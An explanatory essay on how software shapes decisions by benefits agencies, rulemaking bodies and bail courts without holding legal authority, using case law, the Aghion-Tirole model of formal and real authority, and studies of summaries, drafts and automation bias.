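# How machine systems shape institutional decisions without holding legal authority

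## Legal authority and practical influence

Courts, benefits agencies, hospitals and companies use machine systems at many stages of decisions about people. Some are old scoring formulas or fixed rules, and others are large language models or agents built on them that carry out a task over many steps. None of them holds an office, and the law does not ordinarily treat any of them as a person. They still affect who gets a benefit, a job or a hospital bed, sometimes more than the official named on the decision letter does.

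In an invented but ordinary case, a woman applies for a disability benefit and sends the agency sixty pages of medical letters and bank statements. The agency's software condenses them to one page, scores the claim, recommends refusal and places the file in a queue for extra checks. It also finds an appointment that suits both her and an outside doctor. Weeks later, an official opens the file, looks at the page and the score, and signs. The software then fills in a refusal letter, sends it and closes the claim.

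The software has played five roles here, each with a different kind of influence. Condensing the papers is *assistance*, which means preparing material for a decision, such as a summary or a draft, without recommending an outcome. An official who reads only the one page will not notice what the software left out. The score and the recommendation are *advice*, which an official may accept or reject. A departure from what the system recommended is an *override*. The queue is *gatekeeping*, which means that the system settles which cases go forward, wait or stop before an official considers them. Three months without money matter a great deal to the applicant, and no official chose that delay. Finding the appointment is *coordination*, which means giving several people or organisations signals, matches or schedules so that their actions fit together. The doctor and the applicant could each refuse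 the slot, but each expects the other to turn up. Sending the letter and closing the claim are *execution*, which puts a decision into effect with no further human act.

The boundaries between summary, advice and execution are less clear than the definitions suggest. A summary that opens with a missed appointment is close to advice, and a recommendation that takes effect unless somebody objects within two days is close to execution.

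### Persons, offices and delegated powers

A legal person is a human being or organisation that can hold rights and duties, own property, sue and be sued. Kurki (2023), in *Legal Personhood*, describes two established groups: natural persons (human beings once born) and artificial persons such as companies and states. Personhood does not require the ability to act for oneself. Kurki calls an infant a passive legal person, one who holds rights that others administer. The traditional scheme classes everything outside these groups, including software, as things. An agency can own or license software, but cannot owe it wages or sue it for a mistake. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) describes how some American legislatures, beginning with Idaho in 2022, have put this exclusion from personhood into law.

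Even legal personhood would not give a machine the power to decide the claim. The applicant's neighbour is a legal person but has no power to grant her a benefit. That power comes with an *office*, a position to which law or an institution's rules attach powers, and which outlasts whoever holds it. In Britain, many benefits decisions belong to the Secretary of State, a minister who does not see most of the files. Section 2 of the *Social Security Act 1998* allows an officer acting under the minister's authority, or "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible", to make these decisions. The power remains the minister's in either case. This is about as far as a statute can go towards letting a machine decide without giving it legal standing.

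In law, *delegation* means that the holder of a power authorises someone else to exercise it, within limits. This is how a power passes from the head of an institution to the staff who use it. The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) involved a chain of authority of this kind. Legislation gave the Commissioner of Taxation the power to cancel interest on late tax. The Commissioner delegated it to a Deputy Commissioner, and an officer in Hobart had authority to use it in the Deputy Commissioner's name. The process ended with a letter-writing system, which had no legal authority to exercise the power.

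Joseph Pintarich, a taxpayer, owed about $1.16 million, including roughly $335,000 in interest, which he had asked the tax office to cancel. An officer entered some details into a template and did not read the letter the system produced before it went out. The officer had not meant to send that letter, which agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, "inclusive of" interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed from a bank and paid on time. Two of the three judges held that nobody had decided to cancel the interest, because a decision needed both a conclusion and an outward act, and no person had reached the conclusion. They accepted that the result might look unfair, but thought such cases would be rare.

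Justice Kerr dissented, reasoning that the officer had authority, was doing ordinary work, and had sent something that anyone would take for a decision. Kerr doubted that such cases would stay rare, given how much agencies now automate, and added that the expectation of a human mental process behind each decision might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". On either view the letter affected a large sum of money, although on the majority's view that part of it had no legal authority.

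Engineers and managers use "delegation" more loosely, to mean handing over any task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) uses the word this way and draws on management theory, including the principal-agent problem, in which someone hands a task to an agent whose motivations differ from their own. In this sense, an agency can delegate work to software every day without delegating any legal power, so some official assurances are less informative than they sound. Britain's benefits department told the law reform group JUSTICE that it did not make automated decisions. According to JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), the department's position was that automation replaced rules-based processing steps, while the decisions themselves remained with the Secretary of State. That may well be correct about who holds the power, but it does not show how far the processing steps determine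 the outcome, and the law of delegation has no measure for this.

### Formal and real authority

In economic theory, *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a board that they barely control. The board may defer to top executives, who often approve whatever a division proposes. At each level, the person with the right to decide could refuse but seldom does, because the people below know more.

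The model has a superior, who holds formal authority, and a subordinate, who looks for projects and proposes one. There are at least three possible projects, and at first neither person can tell them apart. For each person, at least one project is bad enough that picking blindly is worse than doing nothing. Each then puts effort into learning what the projects are worth. The superior learns the worth of every project with probability E and otherwise learns nothing, and the subordinate does the same with probability e.

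If the superior is informed, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate proposes. If she is uninformed and the subordinate is informed, he proposes his own favourite and she accepts, since on average his proposal is better for her than no project. If neither knows anything, nothing happens. The subordinate's proposal therefore prevails only when the superior is uninformed, which has probability 1 − E, and the subordinate is informed, which has probability e. Multiplying the two gives

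(1 − E)e.

This is the subordinate's real authority, and he has it without any right to decide.

To apply the model to the benefits office, suppose the official independently examines 10% of claims (E = 0.10) and the software gives a usable recommendation in 95% (e = 0.95). The official decides the 10% she examines, and the recommendation determines the outcome in 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, or 85.5%, of claims. In the remaining 4.5%, she has not examined the claim and the software has given no usable recommendation. The model's outcome in these cases is "no project", but a benefits office owes the applicant an answer, so those claims presumably go back into a queue.

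The multiplication assumes that the official's choice of files is unrelated to where the software fails. With these numbers, that assumption matters little, because the recommendation would settle 90% of claims if every failure fell among the files she examines and 85% if none did. The proportion of files she examines matters far more. If she examined half of them, the share would fall to 47.5%.

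Control of this kind need not produce bad decisions. Aghion and Tirole write B for what the superior gains from her preferred project, and α for the fraction of B she can expect when the subordinate gets his preferred one instead. They call α *congruence*. Her expected gain, before the cost of her own effort, is

EB + (1 − E)eαB.

When α is near 1, she loses almost nothing by signing everything. By the same expression, one more unit of E is worth (1 − αe)B to her. If α is 0.8, examining a claim is worth 60% of B when the software produces a usable recommendation half the time, but only 24% when it does so 95% of the time. An official who responds sensibly to a more productive system will check it less, so the system gains influence both because it produces usable recommendations more often and because she checks it less.

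Aghion and Tirole show that a superior also loses control over each subordinate when she must divide her attention among many, and that she is more likely to approve a decision without checking it when it is urgent. A benefits office with a backlog and a statutory deadline has both problems.

### Where the adaptation is weak

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate has interests of his own and works harder at finding projects when he expects to get his way. Close supervision discourages him, so a superior may do better by checking less. The best-run firm in the model even keeps its managers overloaded, because overload makes their promise not to interfere believable. This reasoning does not apply to software, which has no career or perks to protect. Examining more claims does not make the system perform worse on the next one, so an agency that defends light checking has to argue that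 closer checking would take too much of the official's time.

The aims come largely from people who are not present when the decision is made: the system's designers, the *vendor* that supplies it and the *deployer* (the institution that uses it). *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) tested how much a deployer can change. Park gave language models 20 business dilemmas, each with two defensible options, such as whether to halt a food line when contamination is legal but rising. Park then added pressure from shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors to the prompts, and sampled each combination 50 times.

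One comparison tested a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, before and after its vendor's final training. Before that training, pressure reversed the model's recommendation in 20 of the 30 combinations where it had initially favoured the cautious option. After the training, pressure reversed it in 5 of 57. A small commercial model from OpenAI reversed its recommendation in 15 of 60 combinations, and one from Anthropic did so in 1 of 60.

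Part of the contrast is less striking than it looks, because the untrained model favoured the cautious option only 58% of the time even in the dilemmas where it leaned that way, so there was little to reverse. The prompts were also short, and a deployer with a detailed policy manual might have more influence. Rigidity isn't always a fault either, since many deployers would want the food line halted. The narrower finding holds up better. In a separate ranking task, the vendor's training reduced the share of samples in which the Llama model put shareholders first from 69% to 28%, and raised the share in which it put customers first from 8% to 42%. In the benefits office, α therefore depends partly on choices by a company that has never seen the applicant's file.

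The other weakness concerns what "settles" means, because an official may examine a claim carefully and still agree with the recommendation. Suppose that α, still 0.8, is also the chance that the software recommends the outcome an informed official would prefer, as in a simple version of the model. Out of 1,000 claims, she examines 100, and the software has a recommendation in 95 of those. She agrees with it in 76 and overrides it in 19. An auditor who counted only overrides would find a rate of 1.9% and might conclude that she examines almost no claims, although she examines 10%. Counting agreement instead would give 931 outcomes that match the recommendation, which overstates the software's control. It controls only the 855 claims that have a recommendation and that she does not examine.

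Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring influence in human organisations by counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, but warn that subordinates hold back proposals they expect to be rejected. A deployer that tunes software to match what officials usually accept will produce a similarly misleading low count. A better test needs some evidence of what the official would have decided without the software's recommendation, which experiments on reliance try to provide.

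Examination is also a matter of degree. In the model, the superior learns either everything or nothing, and learns it independently of the subordinate. An official who "examines" a claim by reading the software's one-page summary learns only part of what there is to know, and learns it from the software. If half of her examinations are like this, the true E is 5%, and the recommendation settles slightly over 90% of claims.

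An official who has not examined a claim can sometimes still have some control over the decision. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole concede that their uninformed superior approves every proposal only because they assume that even the subordinate's favourite project is no worse for her than no project. If some proposals would seriously harm her, and the subordinate can prove which ones, she can withhold approval until he has ruled those out. A benefits official could similarly require every proposed refusal to come with the medical evidence and the rule the claim fails, without reassessing every claim herself.

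Institutional rules can also shift control with no change in the software. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes a system that recommends how to divide up work. In one office, staff can question the recommendations and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In another, the same recommendations are the default and employees must justify any override, so they may comply even if they distrust the system. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an informed superior can overrule a subordinate without any added burden. If officials must fill in a form and persuade a supervisor for each override, some will accept the recommendation even when they know of a better option, and (1 − E)e will understate the system's influence.

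The formula fits advice best, because the person who receives advice can refuse it. It fits gatekeeping badly because, while the woman's file sits in the queue for extra checks, the official has nothing to accept or override. The official's 10% examination rate doesn't protect the woman until her file leaves the queue.

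## Summaries and drafts that shape a decision before it is made

A summary influences an official's decision by shaping what she knows about a case when she starts to weigh it. It can do this without recommending anything, so she may have nothing to override.

This kind of influence occurs on a large scale in United States federal rulemaking. An agency that wants to make, change or repeal a regulation usually publishes a proposal, takes public comments, and then publishes a final rule with its reasons. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) requires the agency to consider the comments, and courts expect it to answer the significant ones. One person Erickson (2026) interviewed about this work spoke of being "worn down after 1.3 million comments", which is more than any official who signs a rule can read.

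### From the comments to a draft

Suppose a safety agency proposes to require a cheap new shut-off valve on gas pipelines, and a system prepares the public comments for its staff. The system must first retrieve the comments and extract the text of any attachments, and a scanned test report may come out blank. Rules written by people also exclude some material. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), for example, tells commenters that it will generally not consider material stored outside the submission, such as on a website.

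Next, the system selects the comments that look substantive and merges near-identical letters. An engineer who adds a paragraph of test results to a campaign's form letter may lose that paragraph, because the rest of the letter matches thousands of others. The system then groups the remaining comments by theme. A complaint that the valve's seal cracks in the cold could end up under "equipment costs". In a presentation from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, Raab reported that using a single prompt to make a model extract and sort comments produced inconsistent extracts and categories that varied in usefulness. The laboratory's later system works in smaller steps and extracts quotations along with the concerns, so a reader can go back to the commenter's own words.

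When a model summarises comments, it removes numbers and conditions. "The seal failed in 9 of 40 tests below −20 °C" becomes "some commenters raised concerns about cold weather", which is accurate but gives an official no reason to stop. The model may also add an argument that no commenter made.

A machine system can add the most to a decision when it writes a draft, because a draft rule must include a conclusion and reasons whether or not any official has reached them. Raso (2025), in *AI-Generated Regulation*, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, a Department of Transportation proposal on refunds for late baggage, together with the substantive comments, and asked for a final rule. Airlines had sent 14 of the roughly 29 comments and consumer groups four. The proposal gave airlines 12 hours to deliver a bag after a domestic flight before they owed a refund. Claude's draft gave them 18 hours,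 counted from when the passenger filed a report. Raso then supplied just four comments, two from each side. The new draft returned to 12 hours, counted from when the passenger could leave the plane, as in the department's real rule.

Two drafts from one old model are weak evidence, and chance variation between runs could explain part of the difference. Still, the 18-hour draft did not mention the number of letters. It justified the longer deadline by citing the operational difficulties of low-cost and international carriers, a reason an official could find sensible.

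### Twelve comments in a thousand

Suppose the valve proposal draws 1,000 comments. The system assigns each comment to its main argument and lists the five most common: 410 about cost, 270 in support, 150 asking for more time, 80 about paperwork and 45 questioning the agency's legal power. The remaining 45 comments go into a line marked "other concerns". Twelve of these are from engineers who report that the seal cracks in hard frost, which would keep the valve from closing in the weather when people most need a safe gas system. Their objection is decisive, but a summary ordered by frequency leaves it out because only 1.2% of the comments raise it.

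The official sees a summary that covers 95.5% of the comments, and every sentence in it may be accurate. If the system had invented an argument, she could search the comments and find that nobody made it, but if it left one out, she wouldn't know what to search for.

If she read a random sample of 50 comments, she would have about a 54% chance of missing all 12. She would need to read about 220 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, and she would then have to recognise its importance. If only one engineer had written in, she would need to read 950 to have the same chance of finding that comment.

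The ordering is also wrong in principle. EPA tells the public that commenting "is not a vote" and that one well-supported comment is often more informative than a thousand form letters. An agency could ask for arguments ranked by their importance to the rule, but the system would then have to judge importance, and the official would have the same difficulty checking that judgement.

Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, proposes that agencies avoid using a model's output where checking it would take about as much effort as doing the work. It is easier for a lawyer to check whether a model has read one case correctly than whether a rule is consistent with every relevant precedent. Ascher leaves open whether comment summaries are easy enough to check. An agency might test a system on past rulemakings, or compare its summary with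 a sample of comments that staff independently consider significant. Both tests seem worth running, although good results on old rules do not guarantee that the system will catch a new kind of objection. Ascher also suggests prompting a model more than once, since agreement between answers is some evidence of reliability. This would help little with the valve, because every run that orders arguments by frequency will drop the same 12 comments.

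Skerry (2026) goes further in *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for the campaign group Public Citizen, arguing that proper checking, including a search for what is missing, would probably take longer than having experts build the record themselves. That is plausible when an objection appears only once, but when it appears 12 times, reading 220 comments is still much less work than reading 1,000.

### What agencies use and what they plan

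The best-documented system is SweetREX, a tool for finding regulations to repeal. It came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, and reached the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in 2025. HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), a guide for reviewers, describes a spreadsheet with one row for each section of the regulations and a finding on whether a statute requires that section. The guide calls deletion "the default case". A reviewer who agrees that a section can be deleted selects one word and does almost nothing else. A reviewer who wants to keep a section against the tool's finding should write three or four sentences on why it is essential, but needs only about one sentence to delete a section the tool would keep.

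The spreadsheet therefore counts as advice rather than just assistance, and it places the kind of burden on overrides that Yasseri and colleagues describe. The guide's criteria also mix law with policy. Some concern the limits of a statute, while others concern whether a regulation's costs appear to outweigh its benefits or whether it impedes innovation. A reviewer may therefore mistake a policy judgement for the result of legal research when looking at a proposed deletion.

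Goodwin and Salem write in *FAR from the APA* that DOGE had used SweetREX to review more than a thousand of HUD's regulatory sections, and had reportedly used it to write all the deregulations at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The HUD guide also includes slides on later stages, in which the system would group comments by argument, staff would choose which arguments belong in the final rule, and the system would draft the rule. The slides allow 0.2 hours (12 minutes) of legal staff time for analysing and answering 100,000 or more comments, which is at most about seven thousandths of a second per comment. The slides are a promoter's projections and do not show that HUD finished a rule this way.

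Other confirmed uses are more modest. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to classify each commenter as supporting, opposing or neutral on a rule, according to a Bloomberg story excerpted in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). EPA uses machine learning to rank scientific papers for its reviews of air-quality standards. National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026) found in the agency's inventory that one of its regional offices is piloting a system that summarises comments and drafts responses. But EPA says on its own web page, last updated in October 2025, that humans draft the responses. The agency does not class the pilot as high-impact because it considers the output not to be the "principal basis" for decisions, though this is hard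 to establish when the output determines which arguments staff notice.

The Department of Transportation has announced the most ambitious plans. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini, and that a presenter had told staff the model could do 80% to 90% of the writing. In the demonstration, Gemini produced a document resembling a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that it lacked the regulatory text. The department's general counsel told a meeting, "We want good enough." A staff member said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, but the rule was unpublished at the time, so the claim rests on that person's account. *How EPA could use AI in the endangerment repeal* (Chemnick, 2025) raised the possibility that EPA would use AI on comments about repealing its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public,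 though this use was unconfirmed.

Agencies disclose little about their use of AI for summaries and drafts. Federal law requires them to publish inventories of their AI uses, but an entry can be very short. USITC's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026), from the US International Trade Commission, confirms that staff generate first drafts with Microsoft's Copilot and lists between 1 and 100 users. Readers cannot tell from this which documents began as machine drafts. Student Defense (2026), a legal advocacy group, sued the Education Department after its requests for records on AI in the department's rulemaking went unanswered for about three months. The suit shows that the group could not find out whether the department used AI, but it is not evidence that the department did.

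### Why former officials expect court challenges

Former federal officials warned in the Bloomberg story that courts may overturn rules made with AI, because the APA requires reasoned decision-making and agencies generally cannot explain how a model reached its output. Ascher and Lewis describe two likely grounds in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*. A court can strike down a rule as "arbitrary" if the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. The valve rule would be vulnerable on both grounds. Agencies that rely on mathematical models already have to explain their assumptions and methods, and Ascher and Lewis argue that agencies using a language model should also have to explain their choice of model, their prompts and their checks on its output.

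The federal appeals court in Washington has warned that relying on "severely skewed staff summaries" may breach the duty to consider comments. The court was concerned with human staff, but a skewed machine summary would raise the same problem. How much an official must find out for herself is a wider question of responsibility.

Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* supports deregulation and describes "enormous potential" in using AI to search for rules that duplicate or exceed statutes, but it also says a court could strike down a final rule over even a minor error. A search tool that points staff to a regulation is easier to defend than a draft nobody has checked, because staff can still compare the regulation with the statute.

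Anyone who wants to challenge an agency's use of AI first has to learn that the agency used it. In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Ascher suggests submitting a public comment that asks the agency to disclose the prompts, the outputs and the checks that staff performed. Agencies probably owe a reasoned reply to such a comment, though Ascher concedes that existing disclosure duties may not cover every use of AI.

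### What a draft does to the person who uses it

An official can rewrite a draft, so the draft's influence depends partly on whether it changes what she thinks. The strongest evidence comes from experiments on people writing with AI suggestions. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues report two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants. People wrote about contested public issues while an assistant suggested sentence completions that favoured one side. In a survey afterwards, their attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position. The effect was larger than when people read similar suggestions as plain text, so the information alone does not explain it. Most participants did not notice the bias, and warning them about it before or after the task did not remove the effect.

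An earlier experiment, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), found influence in the same direction with a much weaker model. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Writers whose assistant favoured one answer were about twice as likely to argue for it as those without an assistant. Their answers to a later survey shifted the same way, but by less.

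Neither experiment used officials, who know their subject and work on a rule for months. An engineer at the pipeline agency is unlikely to change her mind about valve seals because of an autocomplete suggestion. The results are more worrying for questions on which staff have no firm view yet, such as how much weight to give a small firm's costs. They also provide little evidence about people who edit a finished draft, which is closer to what the Department of Transportation plans.

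In *Ticking the Boxes*, Aida worries about finished drafts because writing a defence of a rule can expose its weaknesses to the writer. An employee told to rebut a comment may develop doubts halfway through, but a manager can prompt a model to "rebut and reject all critical comments" and get a complete set of answers without anyone having that experience. Aida acknowledges the objection that agencies often settle on a rule before the comments arrive, so employees who write the replies may be less open-minded than they seem. Automating the replies would then remove less of value, but still something.

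### Setting the options

A system can influence a decision without changing anyone's opinion. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that authority operates by forming the "option-space" before anyone makes a final choice. For instance, an institution that uses predicted cost to measure need has already settled which people will appear to need help.

Suppose the draft memo on the valve rule presents three options to the official. Adopting the rule is worth 40 on some scale of public benefit, adopting it with a longer deadline is worth 55, and withdrawing it is worth 20. A fourth option, requiring a different seal, would be worth 90, but the summary left out the comments that would have suggested it. The official judges the three options correctly and chooses the second. She is fully informed about the options she was given, so in Aghion and Tirole's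 formula E is 1 and the system's real authority, (1 − E)e, is zero. Yet the public benefit is 35 lower than it would have been with the missing option.

Human staff have always filtered what the people they work for see. When a minister reads a short briefing with a few options, somebody junior has already decided what to leave out. Ascher notes that senior officials have always had to manage fallible subordinates. Staff also miss things when they are tired, and Raso thought that AI summaries could make them less likely to overlook points. It therefore doesn't follow from the option-space argument that machines filter worse than people do.

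Machine drafting takes less staff time, so an agency can attempt more rules with the same staff or fewer, and each official then has less time to notice what a draft leaves out. ProPublica found that the Department of Transportation had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, since President Trump returned to office.

Uniformity in how the comments are read may matter more. Suppose the 12 engineers' comments go to 12 different readers, each with a 30% chance of recognising the objection's importance. If their judgements are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.7 to the power of 12, or about 1.4%. A single system with a 70% chance of recognising it could still be the worse safeguard, because if it misses the objection's importance in one comment, it tends to miss it in all of them. In the extreme case, where it always judges the 12 comments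 alike, it misses it 30% of the time. Real readers share training and instructions, and models vary between runs, so the actual gap is smaller. An agency could narrow it further by having several people, or differently built systems, read the same comments.

A machine's summary may be easier to trace than a person's. An agency can store the prompt, the category given to each comment and every version of the summary, whereas a junior employee seldom records why she left something out. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, describes records and reason-giving as the law's long-standing means of opening expert agencies to oversight. But a log records what the system did with a comment, not why, and Goodwin and Salem point out that agencies usually buy models on ordinary commercial terms, which give them little right to learn how the vendor trained the models. Outsiders also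 cannot examine a stored prompt if the agency refuses to release it.

Some staff already use these systems in a way that loses less information. One of Erickson's interviewees uses AI as "kind of like an indexing tool" to find the passages worth reading, rather than having it read the letters and report what they contain. For the valve rule, an index of every distinct technical claim, however rare, could list the cracked seal on a single line, with links to the 12 comments. The official could read all 12 in far less time than it would take to read a random sample of 220.

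## How advice changes what officials decide

An official has something definite to reject when given a recommendation rather than only a summary. Researchers have studied how often officials reject recommendations, and whether they are right to, most closely in American bail hearings. In these hearings, a judge decides within minutes whether an arrested person can go home before trial. Courts record the system's recommendation and the judge's decision, as well as missed court dates and new arrests for people who go home.

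### From a score to a choice

People design each step that leads to a recommendation. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes the steps in a large mid-Atlantic city. The city's formula adds up points for facts such as a defendant's age at first arrest and number of earlier convictions, giving one total for the risk of missing court (up to 73) and another for the risk of a new arrest (up to 30). The formula then sorts each total into a band from 1 to 6, and the judge's report shows only the bands. A fixed rule turns the bands into a recommendation. For the roughly 16% of defendants in band 6 for new arrests, the recommendation is detention, whatever their band for missing court. For everyone else, it is release, usually with check-ins by phone or in person.

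The report also lists facts that the formula ignores, such as the details of the charges and the defendant's address. A pretrial officer can recommend departing from the formula's advice, and does so in about 8% of cases, nearly always towards detention. Judges generally decide from this report before the hearing, which usually lasts less than five minutes.

Suppose band 6 starts at 20 points. A defendant with 19 points and one with 20 pose almost the same risk, but the judge sees "5, release" for the first and "6, detain" for the second. If the city moved the cut-off to 22, some of its recommendations would change even though its predictions stayed the same. In the real data, release rates fall by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation switches from release to detention. The band changes at the same place, though, so this drop doesn't show how much of the effect comes from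 the recommendation rather than the higher number.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a policy change in Kentucky to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a risk rating. Judges there could already see whether a formula rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, the state added a recommendation not to require money bail from anyone at low or moderate risk, but did not change how risk was calculated. Decisions without money bail rose by about 50% compared with high-risk cases, where no recommendation changed.

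The same policy also told judges to consider the risk levels, which some had ignored. To account for this, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. Judges' behaviour at that line before and after the policy suggested that they had already used the labels in about 80% of cases. After correcting for the rest, Albright put the effect of the recommendation alone at 30% to 40% for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. The recommendation told judges nothing new about these defendants, so whoever sets the line between "release" and "detain" has influence separate from that of whoever built the prediction.

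### Measuring how far advice moves a decision

When advice is a number, researchers can measure its influence as *weight on advice*:

(final − initial) / (advice − initial).

Suppose an official first estimates that a benefit applicant can manage 40% of ordinary daily tasks. The software's estimate is 80%, and she changes hers to 70%. The weight she gave the advice is (70 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.75, so she moved three-quarters of the way to the software's estimate. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 that she adopted it. The measure needs an initial estimate, but officials often see the recommendation before they have formed one. It is also undefined when the official's initial estimate matches the software's, although the agreement may make her more confident.

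A weight of 0.75 can be sensible or reckless. Suppose that neither the official nor the software tends to guess too high or too low, and that their errors are unrelated. The weight that makes the expected squared error of the final estimate as small as possible is then

σ_h² / (σ_h² + σ_a²),

where σ_h is the standard deviation of the human's errors and σ_a that of the advice's. If hers is 20 points and the software's is 10, the best weight is 400/500, or 0.8, and 0.75 is about right. If the numbers are the other way round, the best weight is 0.2 and she has relied on the software far too much. Her move from 40 to 70 looks the same in both cases.

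An official who reads the same file as the software will probably make some of the same mistakes. If her errors are twice as large as the software's and the two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the advice is exactly 1, and her own estimate adds nothing. She usually needs information that a more accurate system lacks in order to improve on its estimate.

The usual measure for yes-or-no decisions is the override rate, which has the same weakness. Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and each judge overrides 100. The first judge's overrides correct 80 wrong recommendations and reverse 20 correct ones, which leaves 40 wrong decisions. The second judge overrides at random, correcting 10 wrong recommendations and reversing 90 correct ones, which leaves 180 wrong decisions. Following every recommendation would have produced 100, so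 only the first judge's overrides helped, even though both judges have an override rate of 10%. When there are two options and all mistakes are equally serious, overrides help only if more than half of them correct an error.

In a study of real judges, Angelova and colleagues found that some improved on the formula when they overrode it and others made things worse. Both groups overrode it at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court that monitored only override rates could not have told them apart.

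### Why officials follow advice or reject it

Early research focused on what people believe about a system's accuracy, and its findings seemed to conflict. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had participants choose whether to stake their pay on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had first watched the model make forecasts were less willing to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human, because they lost confidence in it faster than in the human after seeing a mistake. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), by contrast, Logg, Minson and Moore found that lay people put more weight on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person.

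Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, cites both papers as evidence that neither tendency is general. The papers also conflict less than their titles suggest, because Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had watched the algorithm make mistakes, whereas most of Logg and colleagues' participants had not. Logg and colleagues also found that professional forecasters relied on algorithms less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Like those forecasters, officials are experienced, but many never learn how their decisions turned out, so they may have little chance to gain or lose confidence in a system.

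Officials may also follow a system because they stop looking elsewhere. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) demonstrated it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* with a simulated flight task. Participants with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid missed events the aid failed to flag. They also followed some of its wrong instructions even though fully reliable gauges in front of them contradicted those instructions. Participants with no aid did better at the monitoring task.

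Automation bias is hard to detect from bail records alone. If a judge follows a recommendation to release a defendant who is then arrested again, the recommendation may still have been reasonable, since a person with a 15% risk of arrest will sometimes be arrested. To identify automation bias, a researcher has to know that the evidence the judge had weighed against the recommendation.

Following a recommendation usually saves effort, although some systems create extra work for the people they are meant to help. Meyer cites a review of medical decision support that found clinicians used the systems in only 34.2% of the events where they could have. A doctor may not bother to open another window to get advice, but a judge can't avoid seeing a recommendation that is already in the report.

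Fear of blame can push an official to follow a system's recommendation even when she doubts it. A judge who releases a defendant against the system's advice bears the blame alone if the defendant commits a serious crime, but she can share it with the system's designers if the system recommended release. Albright prefers this explanation for the change in Kentucky. Judges there could already see the defendant's risk level, so adding a recommendation should have changed nothing if recommendations affected only what judges predicted. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because judges might also treat a recommendation as a sign of what the court system wants from them, or use it to save themselves some thought.

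*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before an election, bail judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow algorithmic recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed. The algorithm was presumably no more accurate in those weeks, so public scrutiny is the likelier cause.

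A simple calculation can combine effort and blame. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to the official, explaining an override costs her c, and being wrong after an override costs her a further b in blame. If p is the probability she gives to the recommendation being wrong, she gains by overriding it only when

p > (1 + b + c) / (2 + b).

An official who expects no blame and has no explanation to write overrides the recommendation whenever she is more than 50% sure that it is wrong. If the burden of writing an explanation is 0.4 times the value of a correct decision (c = 0.4), the threshold rises to 70%. If she also expects blame as large as the value of a correct decision (b = 1), it rises to 80%, so an official who is 75% sure that the recommendation is wrong will still sign it. A rule that requires reasons only for overrides raises c for overriding but not for accepting the recommendation.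 HUD's guide for its deregulation tool comes close to such a rule.

This official has noticed the evidence against the recommendation and decided that acting on it isn't worth the trouble. An auditor who compared her signatures with the recommendations could mistake this for automation bias. Training her to be more sceptical would do little, but asking her for a sentence of reasons whether she accepts or rejects a recommendation would remove the difference in effort between the two.

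### People and machines together

Whether officials should follow advice more often depends on how well they and the system each perform alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that each tested people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. To compare tasks as different as diagnosing disease and spotting fake reviews, they expressed 370 results in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores on a task vary.

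On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as officials usually do.

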